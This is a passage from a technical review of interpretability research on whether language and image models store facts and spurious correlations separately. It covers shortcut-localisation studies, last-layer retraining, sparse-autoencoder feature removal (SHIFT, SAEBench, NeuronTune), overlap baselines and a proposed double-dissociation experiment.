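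Zhou and colleagues then restricted attention from a chosen layer onward, so that each token could attend only to itself and the first token. Accuracy on the negated prompts rose by 8 to 21 points, and the best starting layer was always in the second half of the model. These gains are somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the best layer for each model using the same prompts on which they measured accuracy. Still, the gains show that late attention was making the answers worse.

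The association behind this error is true, since frogs are amphibians, but the model wrongly uses it after "not". The link from "amphibian" to "frog" could be stored in a feed-forward layer with other facts, while the late heads cause the model to use it in the wrong context. The experiment establishes the heads' role but not where the link is stored.

Some evidence for wide distribution is weaker than it looks. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) found a head that focused on text in the corner of the image in 62% of 200 chest X-rays. Ablating it in a diagnostic model changed 5% of predictions, and ablating three such heads changed 10%, but neither ablation had a greater effect on the images where the heads focused on the text. They conclude that the model encodes the text redundantly across many components. But the result would be the same if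 the classifier never used the text information from these heads. The researchers had selected the heads for where they attended in a model trained on ordinary photographs, not for their effect on a diagnosis.

### Measuring shortcuts block by block

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, used a more systematic method on image classifiers. They trained four architectures, one of them a transformer called DeiT-Ti, on three tasks with a spurious cue:

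- CIFAR-10, where a digit blended into the corner of each image indicated what the image showed (the figures below are for the more visible of two versions)
- Waterbirds, where a land or water background indicated the type of bird
- CelebA, where a person's gender indicated whether their hair was blond

Each task had a skewed training set, in which the cue nearly always predicted the label, and a clean one, in which the cue didn't help predict it. The researchers divided each network into six blocks, numbered 0 to 5. Block 5 is the single layer that turns the final features into label scores.

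They then trained networks in parallel, with some blocks learning from clean images and the others from skewed versions of the same images. Training them together let the blocks adapt to one another throughout, as they do in ordinary training. If E is the error rate on clean test images, the two measures for a set of blocks S are

encoding(S) = E(all skewed) − E(S clean, rest skewed)

forgetting(S) = E(S skewed, rest clean) − E(all clean)

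Encoding is the error that disappears when S learns from clean data while the rest of the network still learns from skewed data. If encoding is high, S normally makes the spurious cue available to the other blocks. Forgetting is the error that remains when only S learns from skewed data. If forgetting is high, S has lost or obscured proper features, and the other blocks can't make up for this even with clean data. Dividing either measure by E(all skewed) − E(all clean) expresses it as a share of the total error the shortcut adds.

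With digits in the corner, for example, DeiT-Ti had an error rate of 3.4% after clean training and 17.5% after skewed training, so the shortcut added 14.1 points. When the first three blocks learned from clean data and the other three from skewed data, the error rate was about 6.1%. The encoding share of the first three blocks is therefore (17.5 − 6.1) / 14.1, or about 81%.

The next table shows how much each block added to the two shares as the researchers extended S from the first block to the last. All figures are for a DeiT-Ti network first pretrained on other images.

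| Block | Encoding: digit | Encoding: background | Encoding: gender | Forgetting: digit | Forgetting: background | Forgetting: gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 40.3% | 19.1% | 5.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 39.5% | 30.3% | 8.7% | 1.9% | 1.9% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 15.1% | 24.6% | 18.5% | 5.2% | 5.6% | 2.1% |
| 4 | 4.3% | 25.0% | 58.9% | 11.0% | 23.0% | 10.9% |
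| 5 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 7.2% | 80.6% | 68.6% | 84.7% |

Tsoy and Konstantinov summarise this by saying that shallow blocks encode the spurious feature and deep blocks forget the proper one. But where the spurious feature is encoded depends on the cue. DeiT-Ti encoded the digit early, but all four architectures encoded gender mostly in block 4, just before the final layer. Gender in a photograph takes more processing to recognise than a simple visual pattern like a digit in a fixed corner.

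"Forgetting" is also a slightly misleading word for what happens in the last block. That layer only weights features from earlier blocks, so it can give a proper feature little or no weight without erasing it from those blocks. In DeiT-Ti with the digit cue, training just this layer on clean data removed about four-fifths of the performance loss caused by the shortcut, even though the five blocks before it had been trained on skewed data. The proper features must therefore have largely survived in those blocks.

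No single block accounted for a whole shortcut. When the researchers kept one block of DeiT-Ti clean at a time, the encoding shares for the digit cue added up to about 151%, so the blocks' contributions overlap. When they let only one block at a time learn from skewed data, the forgetting shares added up to only about 3%, because the other blocks could adapt. The shortcut needed several blocks to change together. But some blocks mattered far more than others. In ConvNeXt-T, keeping block 3 clean removed 76% of the performance loss caused by the digit shortcut.

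Keeping a block clean can even increase errors. In the VGG-11 network, the error rate rose from 21.3% to 32.5% when block 4 was kept clean while the others learned the gender cue. Tsoy and Konstantinov suggest that block 4 was poorly suited to passing on the cue, so the rest of the network mixed the cue with proper features and corrupted them. Because blocks can interact in this way, it is risky to predict the effect of changing a block from a list of which blocks are important.

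The two measures were significant predictors of how much the shortcut weakened when the researchers changed a block's learning rate or froze the other blocks, but not when they changed its weight decay. Causal tracing was worse at predicting the success of fact edits in GPT-J. But the two measures come from retraining, so they resemble interventions on training more closely than a trace of activations resembles a weight edit.

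Several parts of this work don't carry over to language models. Each middle block of DeiT-Ti contains both attention and feed-forward layers, so the results can't show which of them encoded a cue. The last block is used to pick among a few labels for one task, while a language model's output matrix is used to score every possible next token, so changing its weights to suppress one stereotype would affect much else. The method also needs a clean version of the training data that differs only in the cue, which nobody has for web text. It might work on the film reviews that Eshuijs and colleagues used, where replacing the inserted names would give a clean version, and it could show how much of the actor shortcut GPT-2 encodes in each layer.

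### Retraining only the last layer

Earlier work had suggested that models learn proper features alongside spurious ones. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained an image classifier on Waterbirds, where only 240 of 4,795 training images break the link between bird and background. Its accuracy on the worst-performing group, such as waterbirds on land, was 73.8% on ordinary test images and 93.7% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. A classifier trained without exceptions to the link scored 38.4% and 94% on the same tests. Even that classifier had learned to recognise the birds, but it relied on the background when one was available.

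Kirichenko and colleagues therefore kept the earlier layers unchanged and replaced only the last layer, training the new one on a small set of examples in which every combination of label and cue was equally common. The table shows accuracy on the worst group.

| Task | Spurious cue | Network | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | ResNet-50 | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| CelebA | Gender, for hair colour | ResNet-50 | 46.9% | 88.3% |
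| MultiNLI | Negation words, for contradiction | BERT | 65.9% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments | Mentions of identity groups, for toxicity | BERT | 55.6% | 70.1% |

BERT improved too, so the finding isn't limited to images, but its worst-group accuracy remained much lower. The method failed in one extreme case, where the researchers placed a simple digit above a photograph of a car or truck and made the digit predict the label perfectly. The network learned too little about the vehicles for a new last layer to recover. So a network can fail to learn the proper features if a much easier cue is always available.

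Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, got a related result by retraining one block at a time. Retraining the first block worked best for blurred or noisy images, a middle block for new subtypes of a familiar class, and the last layer for spurious correlations. With only a small amount of new data, retraining the best single part worked better than retraining the whole network. The last-layer result again suggests that the fault lies partly in how that layer weights the features. As with edits to facts, correcting the fault by retraining the last layer doesn't show that the spurious feature is stored there.

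Later studies qualified the success of last-layer retraining, a repair that takes little compute. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied it to medical data and found that it can help the worst-performing group but leaves the network susceptible to spurious correlations. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, tested why it works, using the same four tasks. They found that most of the benefit came from a better balance of examples in the retraining data, which supplies the evidence against the cue. When that data was as unbalanced as the original training set, retraining the last layer didn't help.

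A balanced set is hard to obtain if the cue and the label always occur together. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) addressed this case by training a classifier on a small language model, Pythia-70M, to tell professors from nurses, using data in which gender predicted the profession perfectly. On balanced test data, the classifier's answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time and the profession only 61.9%. They then used sparse autoencoders to break the model's activations into features, and removed those that a human judged irrelevant to the profession. After this, the answers matched the profession 88.5% of the time, or 93.1% after some retraining, and matched gender little more often than chance.

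Marks and colleagues also found that removing 55 features lowered the match with gender to 54.3%, while removing 55 neurons lowered it only to 73.2%. The gender signal was therefore concentrated in a few features but spread over many neurons, which is consistent with superposition. But the study counts any single coordinate of the model's internal vectors as a "neuron", including those in the residual stream and attention outputs. The comparison therefore doesn't show how many feed-forward neurons carried the signal, or whether facts about the same people depended on them.

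## Whether the same layer means the same store

Facts and stereotypes are found in similar layers, but a layer has thousands of neurons and could store them separately. Shared neurons would be better evidence of a common store, but only if facts and stereotypes shared more of them than two unrelated associations do. Removal is a harder test, because if facts and spurious correlations are stored separately, a researcher should be able to delete either one and keep the other.

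### How much overlap to expect

Suppose a researcher studies one layer of 3,072 neurons, lists the 20 highest-scoring neurons for a fact and the 20 highest-scoring for a stereotype, and counts the neurons on both lists. If the lists were random, the expected overlap would be

20 × 20 / 3,072 ≈ 0.13

Only about one pair of lists in eight would share any neuron at all, so two shared neurons would look like a discovery.

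Now suppose that 27 neurons in the layer influence almost every prediction, like the routing neurons that Balogh described in GPT-2 Small. Each list contains seven of these, picked at random, and 13 of the other 3,045 neurons. The expected overlap becomes

7 × 7 / 27 + 13 × 13 / 3,045 ≈ 1.81 + 0.06 = 1.87

That is about 14 times chance, even though the fact and the stereotype share no store. If five of the seven influential neurons are the same on every list, the overlap rises to about 5.2, or 40 times chance. Balogh's results tend toward this case, since some of his 27 neurons appeared for most of his prompts.

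The BERT results have the same problem. Dai and colleagues found an average of 4.13 knowledge neurons per fact among 36,864 neurons, so two random sets of that size would share about 0.0005 neurons on average. Pairs of facts with different relations shared 0.09, nearly 200 times as many. Anyone who used random neurons as the baseline would therefore conclude that unrelated facts share a store too.

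The baseline should therefore be the overlap between unrelated associations, measured with the same method on prompts of the same form, with answers to which the model assigns about equal probability. To compare a fact with a stereotype, researchers should measure how much facts overlap with other facts, how much stereotypes overlap with other stereotypes, and how much each overlaps with something that is neither, such as the choice between "this" and "these". "Nurses work in hospitals" and "nurses are women" may share neurons that respond to nurses in general, so their overlap should be compared with the overlap between two facts about nurses.

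Most of what this comparison needs already exists for BERT-base. Voria and colleagues found 2.49 neurons per stereotype in the cased version. Scaling down the 0.09 neurons shared by unrelated facts to account for these smaller sets gives a baseline of about 0.05 neurons shared by an unrelated fact and stereotype. An average well above that would suggest that stereotypes share something with facts that unrelated facts don't share with each other.

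### Topics and random subsets

Even a good overlap baseline can't help if the search found the wrong neurons. Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues (2024) point out in *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations* that the topic of a conversation can mislead a search for the components behind toxic language. For example, a neuron might be active on every political prompt and no others, in a model that gives toxic replies to 30% of political prompts and 10% of the rest. Toxicity would then be three times as common when the neuron is active, even if the neuron has no effect on it. Comparing toxic and harmless replies to political prompts alone would reveal the mistake.

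To correct for this, the researchers sorted prompts into three topics and weighted the examples so that prompt content and topic were no longer correlated. They estimated how much of a prompt's effect on toxicity passed through each feed-forward layer of Bloomz (1.7 billion parameters) and Phi-3-mini. After the correction, this effect was spread more evenly across the layers, especially in Bloomz.

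These experiments are preliminary. The three topics led to toxic replies at similar rates (between 6.6% and 8.7% in Bloomz), and the researchers did not check whether disabling the layers they identified would reduce toxicity. They also studied whole layers, not single neurons. But the concern applies to comparing facts with stereotypes, and Fotouhi and colleagues expect topic to confound studies of gender bias and factuality too. Researchers usually test facts with prompts about capitals or employers, and stereotypes with prompts about social groups, so a difference in location could come from the difference in topic. Matching the topics could create an overlap unrelated to how either is stored.

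Probes bring a different risk. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to tell ordinary sentences from versions with words inserted, deleted or shuffled. They also tested whether the information was confined to a few "neurons". By this they mean coordinates of the model's internal vectors in all layers, not feed-forward neurons. One set of probes used coordinates selected by an algorithm, and another used random coordinates, averaged over 30 draws.

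Even probes on random subsets of coordinates could distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences to some extent. Probes on the selected coordinates did better, and their advantage grew as the subsets shrank to 0.01% of the total, or about ten coordinates. So some coordinates carry more of the signal than others, but a probe that succeeds with ten selected coordinates does not show that the signal is confined to them. If a probe could predict both a person's birth city and a stereotype about that person from the same 50 neurons, the result would mean little unless probes on 50 random neurons did much worse.

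### Removal as a test of separate stores

To show convincingly that a layer stores facts and stereotypes separately, a test has to show that each can be removed while the other is kept. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation. Removing only the stereotype is not enough, because the stereotype may be more fragile than the facts, so that any damage to the layer destroys it first.

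Let F₁ and S₁ be the drops in accuracy on facts and on stereotypes after removing the fact neurons, and F₂ and S₂ the drops after removing the stereotype neurons. One way to measure separation is

separation = (F₁ − S₁) − (F₂ − S₂)

If removing either the fact neurons or the stereotype neurons lowers the fact score by 10 points and the stereotype score by 40, the result is (10 − 40) − (10 − 40) = 0. The stereotypes are more fragile than the facts, but the choice of neurons made no difference. If removing the fact neurons lowers the fact score by 40 points and the stereotype score by 10, while removing the stereotype neurons lowers them by 12 and 35, the result is 30 + 23 = 53. The measure still needs a comparison with neurons for unrelated associations, since two facts may also be separable from each other.

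The best-developed removal methods come from work on classifiers, and they cover only part of this test.

### SHIFT: removing gender from a profession classifier

Marks and colleagues removed gender from their classifier of professors and nurses using a method they call SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming). In the training biographies, every professor was a man and every nurse a woman.

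The classifier was a single linear layer on top of Pythia-70M. Its input was the average of the model's vectors near the end of the network, and training changed only the classifier's weights. To find out what the classifier relied on, the researchers trained sparse autoencoders at every layer, separately for the attention output, the feed-forward output and the residual stream. They then estimated how much setting each feature to zero would change the classifier's error on the training biographies, and found 67 features with large effects.

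A person then judged whether each of the 67 features was relevant to profession by reading the passages that activated it most and the words whose probabilities changed most when it was removed. The person rejected a feature in the attention output of layer 3 because it responded to female-related words in women's biographies and promoted "husband" and "née", but kept one in the residual stream after layer 2 that responded to "RN" and "nurse". The person judged 55 features irrelevant, and the researchers set them to zero.

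The table shows how often the classifier's answers matched the person's true profession, and how often they matched the person's gender, on balanced test data. The last column gives the classifier's lowest accuracy on any of the four groups, one of which is male nurses.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before SHIFT | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Without the 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
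| Same, after retraining the classifier | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Without 55 features chosen using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Choosing features by human judgement worked at least as well as choosing them with the help of labels, and it worked better for the worst group. The researchers couldn't do the same with neurons because they could hardly interpret any. Human raters gave the most influential features in this task an average interpretability score of 81.5 on a 0–100 scale, compared with 36.0 for the most influential neurons.

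SHIFT shows that a model can represent gender and profession separately enough that one can be removed and the other kept, but it does not show that spurious correlations and facts are stored separately. Many of the features detected pronouns and names, so the classifier's information about gender came from the text of the biography rather than from anything stored in the model. The learned link from gender to profession was in the classifier's weights, because the training never changed Pythia. SHIFT removed the information that link depended on.

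The method also doesn't locate the signal in feed-forward layers, since some of the features were in attention outputs and the residual stream. The researchers didn't test whether Pythia still knew the same facts without the 55 features.

### From SHIFT to a benchmark

Having a person judge every feature is slow, so *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) used a language model instead. The model's filtering mattered little, since scores with and without it had a correlation of 0.81.

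Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, made the task, now called Spurious Correlation Removal, part of a set of eight tests for sparse autoencoders. The benchmark trains a probe to detect the spurious label, such as gender, and sets to zero the features that contribute most to that probe. This is faster than SHIFT, but it gives up SHIFT's main advantage, which was that nobody had to know or label the spurious signal beforehand. The score is

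S = (A_ablated − A_biased) / (A_balanced − A_biased)

where each A is accuracy on the intended label in balanced test data: for the biased classifier after ablation, for the same classifier before it, and for a classifier trained on balanced data. As *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) explains, 1 means that ablation recovered all the accuracy lost to the spurious correlation, and 0 means that it recovered none. On this scale, SHIFT without retraining would score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86.

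Benchmark scores are usually far lower than SHIFT's. In *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) removed 20 features from one layer of Pythia-70M and got scores between 0.003 and 0.066 on four pairs of professions, including professors and nurses. The comparison is loose because SHIFT removed more features, from many places in the model. But it suggests that SHIFT's success may depend on intervening in many places, in which case that success would be poor evidence for a compact store of gender information.

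Karvonen and colleagues set features to zero instead of pushing them to extreme values, for good reason. Pushing a few features hard can change a model's behaviour even if most of the concept is elsewhere, but setting them to zero removes the concept only if the researchers have found all of it.

Low scores are hard to interpret, however, because they vary with the random seed and the number of features removed. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the benchmark five times on the same autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, changing only the seed. The average score was 0.174 with 10 features removed and 0.351 with 500 removed. With 500 removed, a difference of less than 0.086 between two single runs means little.

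A more serious problem is that scores sometimes fell as an autoencoder trained. With 10 features removed, scores fell for two of the four autoencoders Chanin followed, whereas the 2024 paper had found that scores rose with training on average. He also tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features he knew. When the benchmark removed many features, better autoencoders tended to score worse. He concludes that researchers should not use the benchmark to judge autoencoders, and the same doubts apply to using it to judge whether a model keeps two kinds of information separate.

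The suite also contains RAVEL, a test for facts. It checks whether changing features can switch a model's answer for the country Paris is in to Japan while its answer for the language spoken there stays French. RAVEL separates two facts about a city and another test separates gender from profession, but none of the eight tests separates a fact from a spurious correlation.

### NeuronTune

Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *NeuronTune*, look for spurious signals without labels for them and without a human judge. Their "neurons" are the coordinates of the vector that enters a classifier's last layer. For each coordinate i and class y, they compute

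δ = median activation on misclassified examples of y − median activation on correctly classified examples of y

using absolute activations, and they select the coordinate if δ is above zero for any class. They then set the selected coordinates to zero and retrain the last layer on data in which the classes are equally common.

Suppose the class is waterbirds and one coordinate responds to land backgrounds. The classifier mostly fails on waterbirds photographed on land, so the coordinate's median might be 1.2 on the classifier's errors and 0.3 on its correct answers. δ is then 0.9, and the rule selects the coordinate. A coordinate that responds to webbed feet might have medians of 0.4 and 1.1, so δ is −0.7 and the rule does not select it.

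The table shows accuracy on the worst-performing group. Comparing the last two columns separates the effect of suppression from that of retraining.

| Task | Original | Retrained without suppression | Retrained with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 82.7% | 92.2% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 53.9% | 83.1% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 63.4% | 72.1% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 81.5% | 82.4% |

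Suppression helped a lot on the two image tasks and on MultiNLI, but on CivilComments nearly all the improvement came from retraining. The choice of examples for δ also mattered. When Zheng and colleagues computed δ from the training set, which the network may have partly memorised, accuracy on MultiNLI fell to 42.0%, well below the original.

The selected coordinates may not be purely spurious, because Zheng and colleagues expect each one to mix proper and spurious features and select them only by whether high activation goes with errors. Removing a coordinate may therefore discard useful information even if the classifier improves. Like SHIFT, NeuronTune was evaluated on classification, and its evaluation did not measure what happened to facts. The coordinates are also not feed-forward neurons, so even a clean separation wouldn't show where a language model stores facts or spurious correlations.

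Weakening a signal does not remove it, because later layers can still use it. On CelebA, with half of the validation data used for retraining, setting the selected coordinates to zero gave a worst-group accuracy of 87.3%. Shrinking them to a fifth of their size gave 71.5%, no better than the 73.0% from leaving them alone. A likely reason is that the retrained last layer can undo the shrinking by multiplying its weights by five.

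### Hidden but not deleted

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied this problem in a network small enough to trace completely. The network compresses 16 features into four dimensions, so the features have to share directions, and it is trained to reconstruct them. The researchers then trained it to stop outputting one feature, B, but keep outputting the others. In their main experiments, they kept the compression step fixed and changed only the part that produces the outputs.

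After this training, the output for B was almost always zero. The test of whether B was still recoverable was how often an input containing B got a higher output for B than an input without it, with ties counted as half. Over 100 networks, the average after suppression was 0.505, where chance is 0.5. Restoring only the bias of B's output raised it to 0.815. The signal was still there, but the bias had pushed it below zero, where ReLU outputs zero.

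The recovery was real but partial. At a threshold that gave about 1% false alarms, the restored output detected 35.5% of the inputs containing B. Another intervention, replacing ReLU with the absolute value, also made B's output larger, but this was not real recovery, because the output responded more strongly to inputs without B and the score fell to 0.159. A test of whether a "deleted" stereotype has come back therefore needs prompts where the stereotype should not appear.

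Even a failed probe does not prove that the information was deleted. When the researchers let the compression step change during suppression, restoring the bias no longer helped, and a linear probe scored only 0.511. But a more flexible probe, built from decision trees, still scored 0.722. Sparse autoencoders could leave a similar signal behind in language models. Those used for SHIFT failed to capture between 1% and 15% of the variance in Pythia's activations, and setting features to zero does not remove that part.

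The same network shows why shared directions make clean removal difficult. Let A and B be features whose directions have length 1 and a cosine of ρ. Removing everything along B's direction shortens A's to

√(1 − ρ²)

With ρ = 0.6, A keeps 80% of its length. If A and B point in opposite directions, A disappears. A linear edit can remove B and preserve A exactly unless the directions are parallel, but it must amplify some inputs by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²). This minimum is 1.25 for ρ = 0.6 and about 7 for ρ = 0.99.

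Separation is therefore a matter of degree. A fact and a stereotype could use overlapping sets of neurons and still have directions that are easy to tell apart, or their directions could be so similar that removing one badly damages the other. Samanta and colleagues caution that unlearning may work differently in large language models than in their small network, but their geometric argument holds for any two directions in an internal vector.

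### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have trained facts and spurious correlations into the same model under matched conditions, located both with one method, and then removed each in turn. Materials for such an experiment already exist, since Wang, Dong and colleagues built invented biographies in which surnames predict attributes, and Boglioni and colleagues trained invented facts into chosen sets of weights.

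A suitable training set could give each invented person an employer unrelated to their surname and a birth city that the surname usually predicts. The employer is then a fact about one person, and the link from surname to city is a spurious correlation. The two should have the same number of possible answers, similar wording and equal exposure. If each employer appears 100 times and the surname rule holds in 90% of cases, each surname must appear with a birth city about 111 times for 100 of those to fit the rule. To test the rule, researchers would use new people with the same surnames, since the model may have memorised the birth cities of the people in its training data.

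In half of the models, the two attributes should switch roles, so that birth cities are individual facts and surnames predict employers. Otherwise, a difference between cities and companies could be mistaken for a difference between facts and spurious correlations. Each model should also be trained on a third set of associations as a baseline, such as invented nouns with irregular plurals, at the same frequency.

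The researchers would then select the same number of neurons for each kind of association, using one method at comparable token positions, and set each group to zero in turn. The explanations predict different results.

| Neurons removed | If stores are separate | If facts and spurious links share a store | If the neurons serve all predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact neurons | Facts suffer | Facts and spurious links suffer | Everything suffers |
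| Spurious-link neurons | Spurious links suffer | Facts and spurious links suffer | Everything suffers |
| Plural neurons | Plurals suffer | Plurals suffer | Everything suffers |

The method should also be tested on two models in which the storage locations are known. Training could confine facts and spurious correlations to the same 5% of the weights in one model, and to two separate sets of 5% in the other. If the method can't tell these models apart, its results on an ordinary model can't show whether facts and spurious correlations share a store. After each removal, researchers should also check whether other question formats, flexible probes or retraining can recover what was removed, as for edited facts.

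Even if the model sees both kinds of association equally often, it may not learn them equally well. It may learn a surname rule sooner and more firmly than any one person's employer. The researchers would need to compare associations that the model predicts with similar probability, or measure the damage at several stages of training. Otherwise they could again mistake a difference in how strongly the associations were learned for a difference in where they are stored.
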